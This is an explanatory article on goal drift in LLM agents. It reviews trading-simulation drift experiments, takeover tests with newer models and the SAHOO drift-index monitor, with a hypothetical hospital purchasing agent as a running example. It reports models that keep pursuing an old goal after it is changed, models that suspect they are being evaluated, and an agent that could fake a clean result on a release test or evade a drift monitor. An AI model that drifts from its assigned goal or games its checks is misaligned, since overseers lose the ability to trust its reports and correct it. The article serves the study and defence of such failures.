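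Haiku would have passed a test that covered only new decisions. The hospital's agent could fail in the same way by placing every new order with the better supplier while leaving its standing orders for cheaper drugs in place.

Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they cleared the agent's context at the switch but kept its portfolio and instructions, longer periods of profit-seeking no longer led to more drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message of repeated text, drift was usually much lower than in the original runs. They conclude that the agents were mainly imitating their own earlier actions, which would mean that the drift came mostly from the context rather than the weights. Some of the supporting evidence was not statistically significant.

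Menon and colleagues repeated these experiments with newer models and their own score, which returns to zero when an agent recovers. The earlier score for purchases covers the whole period after the switch, so early mistakes still count after the agent has corrected them.

They also reversed the goals, making profit the lasting one, and added a harder test in which GPT-4o-mini ran the simulation first and drifted. Another model then took over with the whole history in its context and had ten steps to correct the drift.

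| Test | Models that consistently went back to the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| Takeover after 30 steps of pressure | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 |
| Takeover after a goal switch at step 16 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Takeover after a goal switch at step 32 | GPT-5.1 |

Without a takeover, most of the newer models returned to the lasting goal with little drift after 32 steps on the temporary one. The main exceptions were Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to identify the current goal correctly but didn't pursue it fully. When models took over from a goal-switching run, they commonly put new money into the right shares but kept the old shares, as Haiku had.

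When the researchers changed a model's goal from profit to emissions partway through without announcing it, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to decide the order in which to treat a queue of patients. Its assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the most seriously ill first. Only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift after taking over from a model under this pressure. The score measures drift from the assigned goal, whether or not that goal is a good one, so a score of zero here means that the agent went back to ignoring medical need.

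In the takeover tests, the model being scored had never drifted. Its weights were the same as in any fresh conversation, and it was given a record of mistakes it hadn't made. The tests therefore measure how well a model resists a misleading history, but they don't show whether an agent whose own values have changed would recover them. Ten steps is also a short time in which to detect a return. If an agent's displacement halved every ten steps, half of it would remain at the end, and the agent would be hard to distinguish from one that was never going to return.

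### A drift index with a stopping rule

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a model that repeatedly improves its own work. Qwen3-8B attempted 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering. After each attempt, it received a new prompt with instructions on what to improve, for up to 20 cycles. Apparently only the prompt changed, not the weights.

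Sahoo and colleagues' Goal Drift Index compares each response with the initial model's. It is a weighted sum of changes in meaning (0.38), the distribution of responses (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). They derived the weights from a small set of human-labelled examples and set the alarm threshold at 0.44. Because the comparison is always with the initial model, drift too small to notice in any one cycle can still build up in the index. They consider such gradual misalignment the most insidious risk of unmonitored self-improvement.

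The index averaged 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness. Quality improved by 18.3, 16.8 and 3.8 per cent respectively. In all three areas the index rose at first, levelled off within about five cycles and on average stayed below the threshold.

The researchers stopped a run as soon as its index passed 0.44, so the average drift may look bounded partly because runs that would have gone much further contributed no later values. The paper also gives the share of runs that converged as 91.5 per cent in one place and 27.5 per cent in another, so it is unclear how many settled. Because the prompts asked for improvements throughout, the results can't show what would happen once that pressure stopped.

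The index also measures changes in text, which are a rough guide to changes in goals. Improving a program changes its text, so improvement raises the index too. The part of the index that measures meaning would add only 0.19 for a response completely unrelated in meaning to the original. If the hospital's agent wrote the same purchase order as before but changed the supplier's name, the index would hardly rise. Giving the agent test choices in which quality and price conflict would reveal the change at once.

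Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade their index might succeed. A release test has the same weakness if the agent can recognise it. An agent whose weight on quality had fallen to 0.3 could answer the test orders as if it were still 0.8, and the engineer would record a perfect return. This is plausible, because Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that models suspected an evaluation. The engineer can make such evasion harder by mixing test orders with ordinary ones and by checking the results against the hospital's invoices, which will show whether an agent that gives the right answers in tests is still buying the cheaper drugs.
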